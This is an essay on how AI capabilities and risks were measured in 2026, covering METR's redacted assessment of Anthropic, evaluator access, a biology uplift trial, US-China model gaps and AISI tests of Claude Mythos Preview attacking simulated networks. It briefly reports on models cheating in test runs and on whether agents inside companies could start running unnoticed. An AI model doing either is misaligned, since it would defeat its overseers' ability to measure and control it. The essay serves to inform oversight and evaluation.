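Which figures matter depends on the danger. Naam's figures are better evidence than METR's curve on whether AI is about to take over AI research, because that research involves untidy work inside companies. Breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks, because it has a clear goal and a program can often check whether the attack has succeeded.

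### Broad indices

Epoch AI's index should be less likely to become too easy for new models, because it draws on many tests. When models get nearly full marks on one test, their scores on the others still differ, and Epoch can add new tests. The index still showed progress in 2026. Naam notes that about five points on it had corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so forecasters could estimate horizons for models METR had not measured. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index this way to estimate that the best available models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

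People have drawn different conclusions from the index. Marcus cited a graph by Naam showing Mythos Preview not far above the existing trend, and saw no cause for panic. Mowshowitz looked at a later version that included unreleased models and was alarmed. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano accept that the pace increased but attribute much of the increase to greater spending. If they are right, the faster pace is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

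A general index also doesn't show whether a model has gained a particular dangerous capability, which is what matters most for a safety decision. A developer whose model gains five points learns that it is better overall, but not whether a beginner could now use it to grow a virus. The index is a little like an estimate of total Soviet military spending, which could rise whether the money went into ICBMs or tanks. It is most useful as a warning that earlier test results are out of date and somebody should rerun the tests for specific capabilities.

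### Harder tests

Researchers built harder tests in 2026, and models soon did well on some of them. In April METR described early results from MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to recreate an existing program. Some of the tasks would take a person weeks, and models could already complete a few of these, including one with 16,000 lines of code.

Tasks that require judgement have lasted better so far. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR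 has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

These tasks again rely on expert opinion, but in a better form than the staff survey. Graders can compare the model's work with a person's, while survey respondents have to imagine what the model might do.

A test can also avoid a ceiling by measuring improvement instead of success, so that no model can get full marks. In July METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI is cheaper. METR tried the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that each further 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models then tried to improve on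 the record, each with up to $10,000 per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The estimate of human labour cost is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

Timing people on every task will get expensive as the tasks get longer. If METR wanted three people to complete each of 20 week-long tasks, the work would take 2,400 hours and cost $360,000 at the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speed contest. Month-long tasks would cost about four times as much, and in the month people needed to complete them, the horizon would grow by about a fifth at its current rate.

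Running the finished test is quicker, but METR says it usually takes at least one to two weeks for each model. The work includes setting up the model, finding a suitable scaffold and checking roughly 1,000 runs for cheating. METR has too few people to do this for every release. In the summer of 2026 it still had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all of which were already public.

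## Who is allowed to look, and who is believed?

METR could test a public model such as GPT-5.5 without asking OpenAI, as any customer could. It needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model that the company uses internally, to read a model's full reasoning, or to use a version without safety training. The United States needed nobody's permission to fly Corona satellites over the Soviet Union, which in 1961 had no practical way to stop them.

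People also believed the analysts who read the satellite photographs, because rival agencies studied the same sites and largely agreed. In AI, the company being evaluated usually chooses its evaluators, decides what they see and has a say in what they publish.

### Who tests now

Developers have the best access. They can test a model at every stage of training, remove its refusals and read all of its reasoning. They also have an interest in the result, since finding a dangerous ability may lead to stronger safeguards and a later release.

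Outside evaluators get only the access that the developer agrees to give them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR and given it free tokens. The time allowed varies widely. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, while METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. Some outside testing takes place just before release. METR dates its summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 tests to 22 September 2026, the day the model came out. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

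Government institutes mostly depend on cooperation too. The British government set up AISI in 2023 without a legal power to demand access to models, so AISI has worked by agreement with developers. By contrast, Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including its source code. Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the Commission could fine a company for refusing. But the Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the European market, so a model used only inside a company may fall outside it.

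American law has required less. A 2025 California law required large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators had been involved in assessing their models, but did not require them to give any evaluators access. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all this. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves.

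### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it could use, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in the question METR was studying met its team frequently. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews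 excluded some topics.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

Most of the publishable evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

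The index had other weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, models were close to full marks on more and more of its tests, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But METR had seen signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, so its estimate could be too low.

#### The part due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It reported that people were still doing the research with AI's help, and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

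Employees gave a much more dramatic account. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people had answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

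METR was more confident that the speed-up had not been caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. An outside analyst who knew only how much computing power Anthropic used for training therefore could not have explained why its progress had doubled in speed.

#### Models that outsiders had never used

Testing only Anthropic's public models would also have given an incomplete picture. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three recent unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October, while METR was still working.

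Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae says METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the new scores made it harder to explain the speed-up as a single jump at Mythos.

American analysts could see from satellite photographs that Soviet crews had started work on a silo, whereas METR learned about Model 4 because Anthropic told it.

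### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. According to Bot Mutiny, a table in the public version lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

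METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report's opening, records that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

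This is a serious argument. If Anthropic has found ways to make research much faster, describing them would help its competitors do the same. But the argument is stronger for descriptions of training methods, which a rival could use, than for estimates of how far research had sped up, from which a rival would learn much less. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

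Anthropic's interests here are unclear. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like news of rapid progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down, which made the same news awkward.

American officials kept their evidence secret in 1961 as well, but the Soviet Union had no say in what they published. Inside the government, five organisations with different interests could argue over the photographs, and the Air Force put its own higher figures in the estimate. Anthropic, the company under examination, decided what to remove, and the outside readers were one small team.

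Most of that team came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, but according to the German reprint, considerable disagreement remained. Evaluators who cannot publish their evidence could still publish each member's estimate and reasons, as the American agencies did in their footnotes, so that outsiders could at least see what the dispute was about.

One reason to believe METR is that its staff had not expected this result. They had thought a large speed-up was unlikely because research tends to get harder as it advances and depends on growing computing power. The Air Force's revised estimate of September 1961 was persuasive for a similar reason, since new evidence had moved the Air Force away from the answer it wanted.

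### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The estimate mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes doubling the pace of that research. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

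In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, and KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Discovering this required an outsider who could compare the public and private versions of the report, because testing Claude could not have revealed it.

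By November, several people had read METR's findings and drawn different conclusions about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. In an amended securities filing the next day, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one.

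People can also disagree about what counts towards the factor of two. Suppose Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase. AI would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Someone who counts the whole speed-up would conclude that Anthropic had reached the threshold, while someone who counts only the part due to AI would put it just below.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with both. The September 1961 range of 10 to 25 launchers was just as wide in proportion, but both ends were far below the number needed for a disarming attack on the United States. At Anthropic the central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, so even a much better measurement might not have settled whether the company had crossed it.

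Mowshowitz accepted METR's result and was not surprised by it. He pointed out that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work, and he wondered why others had not expected the private evidence to support this. He wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary, which would let people Anthropic had not chosen read the evidence.

#### A different answer from Google DeepMind

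In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company's internal index had risen steadily. According to the article, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains.

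Google DeepMind and Anthropic may both be right about themselves. They could be using AI differently, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. Google DeepMind's research may also have sped up within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about something other than what the report had measured. An outsider cannot choose between these explanations without seeing the internal data.

### How the terms have changed

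Anthropic could remove METR's evidence, but it let METR publish its high-level conclusions freely. METR has not always had that freedom.

| Arrangement | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Certain earlier evaluations | Varied | The company had to approve the report |
| Pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | Best internal models and their full reasoning | No approval, but companies could redact or withdraw |
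| Anthropic assessment, August–October 2026 | Wide range of internal research data | Anthropic could redact anything not public |
| Team embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto, and only narrowly defined redactions |

A company that must approve a report can block its publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes dropping the approval requirement in the pilot as a meaningful improvement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. It judged that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop.

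The companies still had a good deal of control. Until they approved the use of their private information, any of them could leave the pilot without METR announcing it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relationships had affected its decisions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

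The right to leave silently is the most troubling of these terms. A company is most likely to withdraw when it dislikes METR's findings, so the published results could come disproportionately from companies with less to hide. American analysts in 1961 knew which parts of the Soviet Union they had not photographed, and allowed for those gaps. Readers of a report produced under these terms cannot tell whether a missing company withdrew or was never asked to take part.

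A report can be redacted without becoming hard to assess. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models, in October 2025, Anthropic showed it drafts with and without the redactions (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) examined each of five redactions. It thought that revealing the passages would harm Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. METR could not offer that reassurance in November, when the missing passages contained most of its best evidence.

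### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It hoped that evaluators who saw the private information could publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as possible. McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from the assessment METR was then finishing.

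NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking much more control over what outside reviewers published.

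A permanent team could solve some of the problems of the November report. Its members could learn of a new internal model while the company was training it, and would not need to negotiate a new investigation each time. They could also follow up on anything unexpected. During the assessment, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

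Working on Anthropic's computers also addresses a developer's reasonable worry about sending its secrets to a small nonprofit. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses, though METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Most outside evaluators will have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier receive a narrow task and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic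 can therefore still block an outside reviewer's report on biological weapons, where the judgement about Mythos 5.1 depended on a handful of experts the company had consulted.

#### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly misleading, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

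In another example, from the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined the offer, METR disclosed it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, since it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and by August 2026 had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's permission, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

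METR's published conclusions are some evidence that this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing developers. In May it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in November it said that the August report had understated the speed-up. Both findings were unwelcome to Anthropic, which had given METR access. But the public can see only the criticisms METR chose to publish, and METR has admitted to withholding some during the pilot.

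Gyges is more convincing about authority. Bank supervisors work for a public body with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove supervisors whose findings it dislikes. METR's team is at Anthropic because the company invited it, and under the voluntary White House accord Anthropic could replace it with another evaluator.

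## Have measurements settled any dispute about AI?

Outsiders could not fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the company had removed most of the evidence. Other measurements are easier to check, and three of them bore on existing disputes: whether AI models help beginners make biological weapons, how far Chinese models trail American ones, and whether Claude Mythos Preview was as good at breaking into computers as Anthropic suggested in the spring of 2026.

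### Help with biological weapons

By 2025 leading models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Some researchers and officials feared that a beginner with such a model could do work that used to take years of training. But much laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a written test does not measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters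 that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The researchers had to guess how many participants would succeed in order to decide how many to recruit. A companion study also collected predictions from biology experts and from forecasters with good track records. All three groups overestimated how many would succeed.

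| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial refuted the prediction for the AI group, because only 4 people finished and a true rate of 27% would have meant about 21. The trial gave much weaker evidence on whether the models helped at all, because so few people succeeded in either group.

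Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It corresponds to d, the chance that a test reveals an ability the model has. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the models doubled a beginner's odds and a 50% chance that they had no effect. After learning only that the trial had found no significant difference, that person should still have put the chance of a doubling at about 40%.

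The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed all but one of them.

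After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they had not planned it in advance, but the top of the range makes a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

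The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group lowered their estimate of how much the models had helped them, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

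These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, and the results came out half a year later, in February 2026. Better models can also stop making mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer system, specialised in biology, that makes far fewer of them. The help that models give with manual work may improve more slowly.

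The trial may also have understated what the models of 2025 could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The researchers also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could enable.

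The trial gave people who had expected a large effect from the models of 2025 good reason to change their minds. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biological threshold. That decision is consistent with the trial, because the model was more than a year newer than most of those the participants used.

### American and Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at a lower cost, and stock markets fell around the world. Since then people have repeatedly announced that China has nearly caught up. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)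 quotes an academic who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put it at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

Other measurements from the same period gave a lag of several months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models soon after their release. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in computer security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It found the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months.

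Both figures came from real test scores, but DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance and included two whose questions were not public.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
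| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Difficult computer security problems (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both score close to full marks on the easier tests, so even a large difference in ability can produce only a small difference in scores. An average over such tests would suggest that the models are nearly equal. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a problem half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 90% of the time.

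The 3% figure has the same weakness. It comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best score was 83.4. That 2.3-point gap could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how quickly scores rise at that level. The Business Times also reports that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

#### The lag in months

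In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. In computer security it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also found a four-month lag on its own security tasks. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests.

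Epoch AI used its capabilities index to compare the two countries over a longer period and found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied a similar index to computer security and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best American models from about half a year earlier.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
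|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, computer security | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, computer security | 4 and 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, computer security | 6–7 months |

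Differences of a few months between these estimates mean little. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In a hypothetical case, the best American model scores 140 at the start of January and 150 at the start of June, and a Chinese model scores 145 at the start of October. The lag is nine months counting from the January model, four counting from the June model, and six and a half if one assumes that American scores rose steadily between the two.

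Token limits could also affect the result. AISI's comparison allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its other work shows that the strongest models gain a great deal from larger limits. The lag might therefore be longer on tasks that take a model many hours.

CAISI is not neutral. In 2025 its parent agency, NIST, announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". A high estimate of the American lead suited him, much as a high estimate of the Soviet missile force had suited the Air Force. CAISI's figures are still credible because AISI and Epoch AI measured similar lags and other people can repeat most of the tests.

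#### Open and secret models

Others can repeat these tests because DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and run it without asking the developer. CAISI ran both models on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. The developer cannot watch such a test, add a hidden instruction, or withdraw the model if the results are embarrassing.

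Testing is harder before the weights are public. In July CAISI and AISI jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only some of their security tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall security ability from a single 41-task benchmark, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

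Outsiders cannot test a secret model, so no benchmark would show it if a Chinese company or ministry were using a much stronger model internally. The published lag therefore measures only the gap between released models.

Qian's ChinaTalk article, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes China as far behind in advanced chips and memory, which is indirect evidence against a large secret Chinese lead in AI. Roland Inlow made the same kind of indirect argument about Soviet missiles in 1960, and it did not persuade the Air Force.

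#### Did anyone change their mind?

The measurements settle the narrow question of whether China leads. As far as anyone can tell from models that outsiders can test, it does not. They have not ended the talk of a closing gap, partly because journalists and analysts use different measures. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, The Korea Times reports, although the model had not changed. By late November, seven weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence announced a record low gap, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

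The figures also do not show why the lag is so short. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Test scores cannot show how much of an ability a developer copied this way. If copying accounts for much of China's progress, its developers may find it easier to follow American models than to overtake them.

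### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, suggesting that the model's ability to attack computer systems made general release too dangerous. It set up a coalition with large technology companies to deal with the risk. Some people took this as a serious warning and others as advertising. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says governments wanted independent verification whichever view was right.

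AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and had been giving AI models the same kinds of security test since 2023, so it could compare the model with its predecessors. Some tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. Others were simulated attacks on whole networks.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model was "a step up" from earlier models, which were already improving quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

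Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but a single success was enough to show the ability.

In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

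CAISI's test results, published in July, are more mixed. They include scores for three leading American models tested with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 57% | 41% | 38% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag exercises | 66% | 71% | 48% |

Mythos Preview was clearly the best on the first test. On the second, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Anthropic was therefore right that its model was unusually capable, but within months the public could use a model that was about as good at some kinds of security work.

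#### What AISI could not determine

The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, and a model was not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI had also built in a route that an attacker could follow. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* emphasises that AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, which in Quinn's view left the main question about the danger unanswered.

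That is fair for a bank with a large security team. It is less comforting for the many organisations whose defences are more like AISI's simulated network than the bank's. A sceptic and an alarmed reader could both accept AISI's results and still disagree about how many such organisations there are, which AISI had not tried to measure.

The clearest change of mind was AISI's own. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's security abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened this to 4.7 months, and by May Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not say whether the pace had changed permanently or this was a one-time jump.

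Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could not keep the ability rare for long. By late July, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 had completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 was still much weaker overall. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target in the 41 tasks that tested known software flaws, while the strongest models did so in about 20. But Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

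The lag between American and Chinese models also gives organisations time to repair their systems. If open-weight models reach a given level of security ability four to seven months after the best closed ones, organisations have about that long before anyone can use the ability without supervision.

### When people agree about the ability

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allows. This should make the measured lag very useful, since governments could use it to work out how long they could wait. But when Qian visited Washington and asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

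American analysts in 1961 could better judge how much a missile gap mattered, because they had calculated how many launchers an attack would take. Nobody has calculated what China could do with a model two months behind the best American one that it could not do with a model eight months behind. Even with a clear calculation, the United States continued its build-up after the missile gap ended, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

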